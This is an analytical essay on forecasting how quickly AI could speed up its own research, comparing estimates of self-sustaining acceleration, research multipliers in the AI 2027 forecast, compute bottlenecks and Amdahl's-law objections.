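In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examined how much each improvement in AI currently adds to research, so they did not have to assume full automation. They looked for the point of "self-sustaining acceleration", at which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

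Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimated that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling every year, so they assumed that a given percentage rise in effort eventually brings the same percentage rise in efficiency. They also estimated that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute. On these figures, a 15% gain in efficiency raises the index by about one point. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself if each one-point gain raises research effort by at least 15%. If it raises effort by less, the loop dies out.

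To see how close AI companies are to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers, but in 2026 Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. They concluded that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is growing stronger.

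This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of software progress, from Epoch AI's newsletter, of around tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% rate. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23%. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent increase in the rate. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the rate would already be at the threshold.

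Chan and colleagues cited an earlier version of this work when they wrote that productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but were likely approaching it. Their claim that gains had not reached that level depends on the choice of a threefold rate of software progress. The claim that gains were approaching it has better support, since AI has clearly become more useful to researchers.

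Passing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting takeoff either. Cunningham and colleagues described "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of model development until another part limits overall progress or the first part reaches a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. They also considered a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most economically valuable work. The multiplier would then rise sharply, but takeoff in the broader sense might not happen.

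### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo and Lifland's later work, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), replaced the fixed schedule with a three-stage simulation. The first stage ends with an automated coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters extended the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete at a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long a skilled person would take. They adjusted the trend for growth in compute and staff and for AI's own help with research. The second stage covers research taste (skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them) and ends with a superhuman researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence.

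Taste matters so much because experiment compute is limited. Once coding takes little time, improving it further adds little, but better taste still gets more out of each experiment. The fastest takeoffs therefore usually depend on whether AI's taste improves quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This is another form of the condition on *r*.

With Lifland's median settings, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the multiplier would take about 20% longer than the last, whereas in *AI 2027* each took roughly 30% less time. Taste alone does shorten the doublings in 38% of the simulations. Growing compute and better coding also speed up progress, so a fast takeoff is possible even when the doublings don't shorten this way. The simulations gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and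 a 43% chance of doing so within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo called the model the best existing one of the process but trusted it less on takeoff speed than on the date of the automated coder.

In 2026 the forecasters added coding uplift and company revenue as ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, and each forecaster chose their own weights for the three methods. They also changed the model so that a software improvement takes effect only after the company has trained with it, which adds a delay to the feedback loop. They judged that real events were moving about 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

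### Objections to the measure

The human-only times are the weakest numbers in the conversion, and any error in them carries through to the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19 years for the second gap would become 60 if people needed 10 years instead of 5 to get from a median researcher to a superhuman one, and the gap would then take about 11 months instead of under 4. Their 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.3 to 380 years for that gap and from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years for the last one. A million years of human work would take about 1,700 years even with a multiplier rising from 250 to 2,000. They thought that upper end was probably too high, though they could imagine software progress slowing dramatically on fixed hardware.

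No experiment can check these figures, because it would mean keeping a laboratory's hardware and staff fixed for 95 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that there was too little evidence to forecast takeoff without relying on intuition. This is a fair defence of making the forecast, but not of treating its dates as precise. The intervals are also too narrow, because the simulation varied the human-only times but kept the multipliers fixed. Three professional forecasters put the second gap at 11.5 years of human work, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but expected it to take about a year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years. The forecasters apparently trusted the multipliers much less.

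Leaving diminishing returns out of the multiplier makes this problem worse. Kokotajlo and Lifland put them into the human-only times instead, so the least certain part of the forecast also includes one of its most important effects. This effect is easy to overlook. In 2025 they found that their model for forecasting the arrival of the superhuman coder treated a lasting twofold uplift as permanently doubling the growth rate of software efficiency. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a one-time doubling of research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. Correcting this and lowering the speedups they expected from early AI systems pushed their forecast back by about two years.

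Holding hardware fixed can bias the forecast in either direction. Companies will probably keep buying chips during a takeoff, and AI that earns more revenue can pay for more of them, so a real takeoff could be faster than the software-only calculation suggests. But the estimates of *r* use data from years when compute grew rapidly, and Chan and colleagues noted that some gains credited to software may have been possible only because of that growth. In that case, *r* would be lower on fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues considered an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the scale that the available training compute can support. A company could then speed up its algorithm research by a factor of hundreds and still gain almost nothing until it had more chips.

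## Faster researchers and faster research

Doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of software progress, because their experiments still need chips. Suppose a laboratory's staff can prepare 100 experiments a week, enough to use all its chips. If everyone starts working twice as fast, they can prepare 200, but the laboratory has no more compute than before. It has to drop half of the experiments or run each one with half the compute. It still gains something, since it can choose the best 100 of the 200 or plan each one more carefully. Forecasters disagree about how much it gains, and the multipliers in *AI 2027* depend on the size of that gain.

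### Four hours of work for every hour

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt asked what Anthropic could mean by the fourfold productivity gain its staff had reported. On one straightforward reading, the company is as productive with its current use of AI as it would be if its staff had no AI but each did four hours of work for every hour that passes, without burning out. Its researcher uplift would then be 4. The extra hours cover meetings, writing and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt calls this "serial labor acceleration".

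Other measures of productivity can give much higher numbers for the same company. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Suppose a researcher would never have spent three days building a chart viewer by hand, but spends an hour getting an AI agent to build it. This measure counts the full three days, while researcher uplift counts only what the viewer was worth to her research. The share of work that AI does is even harder to interpret. Greenblatt thought AI doing 90% of the work could be far less useful than a tenfold uplift, depending on how the work is counted.

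### From uplift to research speed

To convert researcher uplift into a progress multiplier, Greenblatt used the approximation

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

Each quantity is a multiple of its value without AI. If experiment compute stays the same, the second factor is 1, and doubling labour speed makes research 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast.

The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumed that a company with X times the labour speed and X times the experiment compute would make progress X times as fast. He gave no derivation for the split between them and presented it as his own judgement, adding that 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, were also somewhat plausible. He trusted the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold. The table shows how much the split matters. Its last column uses his assumption that software supplies two thirds of AI progress,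 so doubling overall progress takes a software multiplier of 2.5.

| Exponent on labour | Research speed at an uplift of 4 | Uplift that doubles software progress | Uplift that doubles overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Kwa applied the formula to an uplift of 2.83, which he had inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code output, and calculated that research was 1.77 times as fast. He calculated that doubling the original speed would take an uplift of 3.52 and treated this as the point where Anthropic would reach its safety threshold. But the threshold concerns AI progress as a whole, so on Greenblatt's figures the relevant uplift is 5.3. Greenblatt understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observed, which would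 be about 40 if it meant researcher uplift. Greenblatt was very sceptical. By his formula, an uplift of 40 would make software progress 7.6 times as fast and overall progress more than 5 times as fast.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the exponent on compute from what companies spend. In a competitive market, an input's share of research spending should match its contribution to output. They guessed that 59 to 75% of research spending goes on compute rather than staff and took 0.67 as the exponent, which leaves 0.33 for labour. An uplift of 4 would then make research only 1.6 times as fast. This is probably too low for researcher uplift, because a payroll mostly buys more people rather than faster thinking, so spending is weak evidence of what faster thinking would be worth.

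Growth in compute also speeds up research. Kwa noted that compute is tripling every year, which by the formula makes research 3^0.45 = 1.6 times as fast each year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.52, research would be about 5.1 times as fast as with the original compute and no AI, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The progress multiplier would be only 2, because the other factor of 2.5 comes from the added compute.

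### Faster workers, more workers and better workers

AI can add to a laboratory's labour by speeding up existing staff, adding workers, or providing workers who have better judgement. Extra speed helps more than the same increase in numbers. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast can finish a chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time, but ten researchers working at normal speed have to divide it up, and some steps cannot start until others are finished.

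The penalty for adding workers probably grows with the size of the workforce. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assumed that a fivefold increase in staff from 800 to 4,000 and a fiftyfold increase from 4,000 to 200,000 would each multiply progress by about 3.

Better researchers can get more out of the same chips because they pick more informative experiments and so need fewer of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked the eight friends in their survey how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4. That would be a large speedup with no extra compute, but the estimate is based on eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company.

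### How *AI 2027* reached 25

Superhuman AI researchers supply all three kinds of extra labour, since they are as good as the best human researcher, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. To estimate their multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with speed alone.

They imagined replacing every employee with a digital copy that worked 30 times as fast. Each copy would have a thirtieth as much compute for every hour of its own work. To estimate how much the reduced compute would slow research, they used an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers. The median respondent expected to work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute, and the answers ranged from 20% to 100%. A Twitter poll with 185 responses asked only about having ten times more compute, and the median answer was a speedup of between 1.2 and 2.

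Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because frontier research uses more compute than the respondents' work did. They then estimated that with a thirtieth of the compute, researchers would work at about 22% of their speed, so a 30-fold speedup would yield a factor of about 7 (30 × 22%). Extrapolating from 60% at a constant rate would have given about 14, so their adjustment halved the estimate. A factor of 7 corresponds to an exponent on labour of about 0.57, close to Greenblatt's 0.55. The agreement is weak confirmation, since both numbers are judgements by forecasters who have worked together.

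They multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, who could monitor running experiments, check their designs or pursue theory that needs little compute. They multiplied by another 2.5 because every worker would be as good as the best. The full gap between an all-median and an all-best workforce was a factor of 6.25, but they judged that today's mixed workforce was already halfway across it on a logarithmic scale, so they took the square root. They then cut the product, about 52, roughly in half because copies of one AI system might share the same blind spots, a penalty they called a wild guess. The result was 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139.

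Kokotajlo and Lifland based a second estimate on Forethought's interviews, in which guesses for overall progress averaged about 5. They doubled this to get a figure for software alone and multiplied it by the same 2.5 for better workers, which gave 24. They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely and settled on 25. However, both methods use the 2.5 from the survey of eight, so they are not independent.

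In a third method, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 by separate guesses for each further benefit, such as running smaller experiments, stopping failed ones early and choosing better ones. The result was 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They had some reason to distrust the method, because the benefits overlap. Skipping an experiment, for example, removes any saving from making it smaller. When Forethought's interviewees estimated the benefits one by one, their answers multiplied to an average of about 14, compared with their direct guess of 5. But Kokotajlo and Lifland had also reached the superhuman coder's 5 by multiplying separate guesses to get 5.8 and rounding down. They acknowledged that the implausible 417 was a reason to think the 5 might be too high as well.

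### Can labour make up for scarce chips?

Sceptics of a fast takeoff argue that the need for experiments will limit it, however good the AI researchers are. Tom Davidson set out their case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argue that nobody can work out from first principles which methods will succeed, so someone has to test them. Better planning saves some compute, but ideas keep getting harder to find and each new one takes more testing. Once experiments are as efficient as possible, progress on a fixed number of chips slows.

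Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. In the usual formula, if *L* is labour and *C* is experiment compute,

research speed = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At σ = 1 this becomes a formula like Greenblatt's, with both exponents equal to 0.5, and adding labour can speed up research without limit. When σ is below 1, research speed has a ceiling that adding labour can't raise. The table gives the speed for various increases in labour with compute held fixed.

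| Elasticity of substitution | 4 times the labour | 30 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even unlimited superintelligent labour could make it at most about 6 times as fast. But when researchers are 4 times as productive, the elasticity hardly affects the speed of research, so the sceptics could be right about the ceiling even if no laboratory's current speedup shows it.

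Davidson thought the manufacturing figures were a poor guide. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of 2, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also reflect the effect of hiring more workers, while AI workers would be getting smarter and faster. And AI researchers can test ideas on smaller models, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. After talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, he thought a ceiling below 10 was implausible and the elasticity was most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute might not slow a takeoff much until its later stages.

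Davidson also argued that the number of experiments is what matters, and that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and a laboratory with fixed chips cannot run more of those. Davidson answered that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet software progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against a strict limit on progress from compute. It doesn't rule out a softer limit, because the research workforce grew over the same years and may have made up for the fall in experiments.

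To address the dispute, Greenblatt and Lifland imagined companies with equal total compute but very different amounts of labour. NormalCorp, which resembles a future frontier laboratory, has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none better than today's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class ones and 50 years. Greenblatt guessed that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. He argued that if having so much less labour slows progress by a factor of 10, having a similar amount more should speed it up by at least that much. His best guess for AutomatedCorp was a factor of 20.

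Slowing researchers down and speeding them up may not have symmetrical effects. A wheat farmer who loses nearly all her water loses most of her crop, but she gains little from having a hundred times as much as she needs. Greenblatt replied that research compute has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, so today's balance of labour and chips is unlikely to be special. One critic pointed out that the field had years to adapt to that growth. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and no methods for using them, whereas a company that had always had so few people would have automated far more of its testing. The thought experiment therefore probably overstates how much slow labour would hold research back and, by the same reasoning, how much fast labour would speed it up.

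### Evidence that could settle it

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they examined how strongly the companies shifted from staff to chips. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean labour replaces compute easily. Their second model, which counted frontier-sized experiments instead of raw compute, gave −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean labour cannot replace those experiments at all.

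Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so the second result depends heavily on their assumption that it was always a third of training compute, which they based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warned that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed. The first model has somewhat better data but ignores the growth in the size of the experiments that laboratories need. Neither estimate is a strong basis for a forecast.

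The exponent on labour matters a great deal for takeoff speed. Ho and Whitfill calculated that if it is only a third, their estimates of *r* should be divided by three, which puts them all below 1, the level needed for acceleration. With Greenblatt's 0.55, the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to about 0.7 to 1.0. These reductions assume that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need, which Davidson disputes.

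Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would measure how compute affects discovery, instead of relying on six people's guesses about working with a tenth of their compute. They also proposed checking how often algorithms that succeed in small training runs still work in large ones. If researchers with small budgets found nearly as many improvements, and those improvements held up at scale, choosing experiments better could save compute. If most of the improvements failed in large runs, progress would be limited by the number of large experiments. Few organisations could run the second test, because it needs as much compute as a frontier training run.

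The laboratories could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues asked for figures on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company and how each divides its research spending among staff, data, compute for experiments and compute for running AI used in research. The spending figures would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio with real data, but only an experiment can vary a researcher's compute while holding everything else fixed.

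## Uneven speedups across research tasks

AI speeds up some research tasks much more than others. A coding agent might write an analysis script in a tenth of the usual time but contribute nothing to the meeting where the team decides what to analyse. Combining these speedups into a single number for researcher uplift requires knowing how much of the week each task takes and whether doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another.

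### Amdahl's law

The simplest way to combine speedups comes from computing. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that several processors can share, so the rest limits the overall speedup. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes her coding ten times as fast. Her 20 hours of coding shrink to 2, but the other 20 hours stay, so the same work takes 22 hours and her research is about 1.8 times as fast (40 ÷ 22). Even if coding took no time, 20 hours would remain, so the speedup can never exceed 2.

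If *b* is the share of her time that coding took before AI, and *g* is the coding uplift, her researcher uplift *U* is

*U* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *b*) + *b*/*g*).

*U* stays below 1 ÷ (1 − *b*) however large *g* becomes. With several tasks, the new working time is the sum of each task's share of the old week divided by that task's speedup. If coding (50% of the week) goes ten times as fast, analysis (30%) goes twice as fast and meetings (20%) go no faster, the work takes 5 + 15 + 20 = 40% as long as before, an uplift of 2.5. Meetings then fill half of the working time, up from a fifth.

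*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI-assisted work in general. AI agents correspond to the processors, and the part of a job that is new enough to need human thought corresponds to the part of a program that processors cannot share. The paper also cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint that people can use extra capacity to take on more work instead of finishing a fixed job sooner. The researcher with 18 free hours will presumably do more research, but how much that adds depends on what she can usefully do with much more code.

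### When extra code can replace other work

Amdahl's law applies if research needs coding and everything else in fixed proportions. Kwa used a more general formula:

*U* = [*b* × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − *b*)]^(1/(σ−1)).

*U*, *b* and *g* mean the same as before, and σ is an elasticity of substitution, this time between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. The formula leaves out AI help with the other tasks and assumes that she divides her time in the most productive way. At σ = 1 it becomes *U* = *g*^*b*. The table shows the same case, in which coding takes half of her time and becomes ten times as fast.

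| Elasticity of substitution | Researcher uplift | Share of time she now spends coding | Uplift if coding took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 9% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 24% | 4 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 50% | No limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | 91% | No limit |

At σ = 0, Kwa compares code and other work to left and right shoes. Every project needs a fixed amount of each, so extra code doesn't help without more of the other work, and the overall speedup follows Amdahl's law. A researcher who codes faster spends most of the time she saves on the rest of her work.

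At σ = 1, extra code always increases research output, but each addition helps less than the one before. She still codes for half the week and produces ten times as much code, perhaps testing each idea on many more datasets. Her research output rises by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

At σ = 2, coding can substitute for much of the researcher's other work. If she has ten designs, she can build and test all of them instead of thinking hard about which to try. She therefore spends almost all week coding, and her uplift is three times what Amdahl's law would give.

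Direct evidence on this elasticity is scarce. Kwa inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code output that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used 0.61 for substitution between research tasks in general, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The 0.61 comes from GATE, an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. Models of this type draw on estimates for labour and capital, and Davidson thought such estimates were a poor guide to AI research.

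The choice of σ matters most when AI can do nearly all of the work. With σ = 0.61, an AI that did half of all research tasks instantly could speed up research at most 5.9 times, and one that did 90% of them could speed it up at most about 370 times. Under Amdahl's law, where σ = 0, the limits are 2 and 10. Someone unsure whether σ is 0 or 0.61 can say fairly little about how much an AI that does 90% of research tasks would speed up research.

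### From coding 100 times faster to research 5 times faster

Kokotajlo and Lifland faced this problem when they estimated a multiplier for the superhuman coder. They put the speedup in coding at about 100 times, because the superhuman coder is 30 times faster than the company's best coder, it runs as many copies, and most human coders are not as good as the best. They expected a much smaller speedup in research, because the superhuman coder would do little to shorten the time people spend waiting for experiments, discussing results and planning the next ones. They listed the ways a laboratory could benefit from almost instant coding and guessed a range for each.

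| Effect of almost instant coding | Multiplies research speed by |
|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lost diversity | 0.8 to 1 |

Flexible prioritisation means moving chips to the most valuable project. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that if a team with a fifth of the company's compute got all of it today, the team would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would do little of use while people wrote the next experiment. With almost instant coding, they thought the team would go about 5 times as fast. But the other four teams would have to stop, so the company gains only if its projects differ in value. A gain of 1.5 to 3 times implies that the best project is worth that many times as much as the average one.

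Abundant AI coding labor also lets every team look for ways to shrink its experiments, and lets the company do more research that needs little compute. It reduces waste because AI can check each experiment for bugs beforehand and monitor it as it runs. Medium-sized experiments often run overnight unattended, and an AI monitor could stop one as soon as the result was clear. More complex experiments test more variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations. The last factor lowers the total to allow for blind spots that copies of one AI system may share.

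Taking the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale and multiplying them gives about 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gave the same figure, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. They noted that the superhuman coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which would raise the number. Time spent thinking and planning might also limit research sooner than they expected, which would lower it. They settled on 5 and called it a guess.

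By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of researchers' time, making it 100 times as fast gives an uplift of 1.98. At that speed, coding would have to take 81% of their time to give an uplift of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 5 because most of their list concerns getting more out of the company's chips, so their estimate depends largely on how well labour can make up for scarce compute.

### A bet against Amdahl's law

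The later multipliers in *AI 2027* are much larger, rising to 2,000, and the blogger Steve Newman objected to them in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). His first premise was that the forecast needs enormous speedups to fit more than a century of human work into a short time.

He then argued that AI research involves far more than designing, running and analysing experiments. People also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test models for safety. As laboratories train models for more fields, such as law or business planning, they may need experts in each to help produce data and judge the models' answers.

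Newman's third premise was that some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. By Amdahl's law, the activities that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain. He concluded that very large speedups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of the work, and he described a forecast multiplier of 2,000 as "pricing to perfection".

If each task's share of the work is fixed, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the multiplier. For a multiplier of 5, they can take at most 20% of the original working time, or one day in a five-day week. For a multiplier of 25, they can take at most 4%, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. For a multiplier of 2,000, they can take at most 0.05%, or 72 seconds of that week.

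Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated a simpler version of this objection, in which a task that takes 10% of researchers' time limits the speedup to a factor of 10. They replied that the time tasks currently take does not limit the speed of the whole process. They gave the example of an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no help with implementing them. Much better experiments yield more progress from the same implementation work, so the multiplier can exceed 2, the limit that Amdahl's law seems to set if implementation takes half of researchers' time. They argued that in general, choosing experiments that are *N* times as valuable multiplies the speed of research by *N*, whatever happens to the other tasks.

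### Testing the reply

The reply is correct about work that people do once per experiment. Suppose a team spends half its time choosing experiments and half implementing them. If AI makes each experiment three times as valuable, research goes three times as fast even if the team saves no time. If AI also makes choosing instant, research goes six times as fast. Amdahl's law only accounts for time saved, so it leaves out the increase in each experiment's value.

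Some work has to be done for each improvement to the model, however many experiments led to it. Suppose a team spends 50% of its time implementing experiments, 40% choosing them and 10% gathering data from people to train the improved model. If experiments become three times as valuable, the team needs only a third as many for the same progress, so the first two tasks shrink from 90% of the original time to 30%. The data work still takes 10%, so the total is 40% and research goes 2.5 times as fast. Even with perfect experiments, research could go at most 10 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected synthetic data to ease this bottleneck. That may well be right, but the argument covers only data, and every other task of this kind would need its own.

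Newman similarly wrote that progress is not simply the product of experiment quality and implementation speed. Lifland acknowledged in the comments on Newman's post that this objection was more sophisticated than the one the forecast had answered.

Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves expected AI to master implementing experiments before it mastered choosing them, so the reply does little to support the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5. Newman expected a long gap between the two, whereas Lifland thought it might be short.

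The size of *N* is uncertain too. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from their survey of eight people, in which the best researchers' choices were about three times as valuable as the median researcher's. They thought AI at the limits of intelligence could choose at least 1,000 times better than the best people, mainly because they saw no sign of diminishing returns at the top of the human range. Their evidence supports an *N* of about 3 much more strongly than an *N* of 1,000.

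### Milestones without a weak skill

Newman withdrew part of his objection in a follow-up post, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Ryan Greenblatt had pointed out that each milestone depends on an AI's weakest important skill, so a superhuman AI researcher must outdo people at whatever task would otherwise hold research back. Newman had assumed that the term covered only the work of someone with the job title "AI researcher".

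Newman had earlier given an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little help with 10 of them. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. A commenter replied that an AI only as good as people at those 10 would still do them 30 times as fast, which raises the limit to 3,000. Newman answered that speed is useless if the AI's work on a task is too poor to use. He was right, but an AI whose work was that poor on some tasks would not yet be a superhuman researcher.

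This answers the objection to multipliers of 25 and above, but people might need much longer to build the superhuman researcher, because it arrives only when AI has mastered the last difficult task. Newman thought the forecast's range of 1.5 to 10 years of human work was unreasonably short. One commenter thought that the multipliers in *AI 2027* were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, which on balance implied a somewhat slower takeoff, and Newman found that quite plausible.

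Amdahl's law also applies between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation assumes that the multiplier rises smoothly from 5 to 25. Suppose instead that AI makes a task 100 times faster once it can do the task, and no faster before then. If research needs fixed proportions of each task, the multiplier is 4.8 when AI can do 80% of the work, 9.2 at 90%, 50 at 99% and 100 when it can do everything, so most of the increase comes near the end. If the multiplier stayed near 5 until just before the superhuman researcher arrived, the first gap would take about 0.8 years instead of 0.4.

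Progress then depends on how fast the remaining human tasks disappear. Tadepalli modelled AI gradually taking over research tasks while the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks come to limit the pace of progress, however efficient AI becomes at the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research input shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. At an elasticity of 0.61, this raises the ceiling on research about 11-fold, far more than the doubling needed to keep progress accelerating. In about 15% of the simulations, the share shrank too slowly.

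This is not reassuring for those who forecast a fast takeoff, because Tadepalli measured a task's difficulty only by how long it takes a skilled person. In the model, an AI that can do eight-hour programming tasks can also do every other kind of eight-hour research task, which is what Newman doubts.

### Why easily checked work speeds up first

AI has improved unevenly partly because of how laboratories train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months and a large training run. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a similar reason for expecting AI to master implementation first, and added that AI has plenty of existing code to learn from.

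Benchmarks show some of this unevenness. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. On those three, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI warned that progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

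The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without external tools. A computer can also score these tasks, so being easy to check is apparently not enough for progress to accelerate. Epoch AI suggested that laboratories had not focused their training on these conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

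The same pattern may hold within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help more with making trained models cheaper to run, where checking an improvement takes few resources, than with designing new architectures, where checking takes many. Amdahl's law then applies to algorithms as well as to working hours. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the two together become only 1.82 times as efficient.

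Lifland doubted that the unevenness would last. A months-long coding project has few intermediate results that a computer can check, and its goals are often vague, so he expected AI to master such projects not long before less tidy work. If he is right, fewer tasks will lag far behind once AI can do long projects. But the superhuman coder would then need many of a good researcher's skills and might arrive later than a trend in short coding tasks suggests.

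### What an average hides

Researchers change how they spend their time when one task becomes faster, so an average speedup depends on whether it uses their hours from before or after the change. In the example with tenfold coding, averaging over the researcher's old week gives (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5, which equals her true uplift only if σ is 2. For σ of 0, 1 and 2, averaging over her new week gives 1.8, 5.5 and 9.2, while her true uplift is 1.8, 3.2 and 5.5. The average over the new week is right only when σ is 0. When σ is higher, asking researchers how much faster AI makes their current work will overstate the uplift.

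Speedups also vary within coding. In one of Kwa's cases for Anthropic, AI makes low-stakes code about 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. Researcher uplift in that case is about 2.5, so an engineer who timed herself on a throwaway script would measure a speedup about nine times her uplift.

Even a correct multiplier doesn't show which task is holding research back. Suppose coding is half of the work at two laboratories, and tasks must be done in fixed proportions. In the first, AI makes coding 100 times as fast and doesn't speed up anything else. In the second, AI makes everything twice as fast. Both have an uplift of about 2. If the next model doubles the speed of coding again, the first laboratory gains almost nothing, while the second rises to 2.7. If it instead doubles the speed of everything except coding, the first rises to 3.9 and the second to 2.7. A forecast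 based only on the uplift of 2 would treat the two laboratories as the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland knew they were simplifying when they advised reducing such differences, including differences in which research people pursue, to a single dimension.

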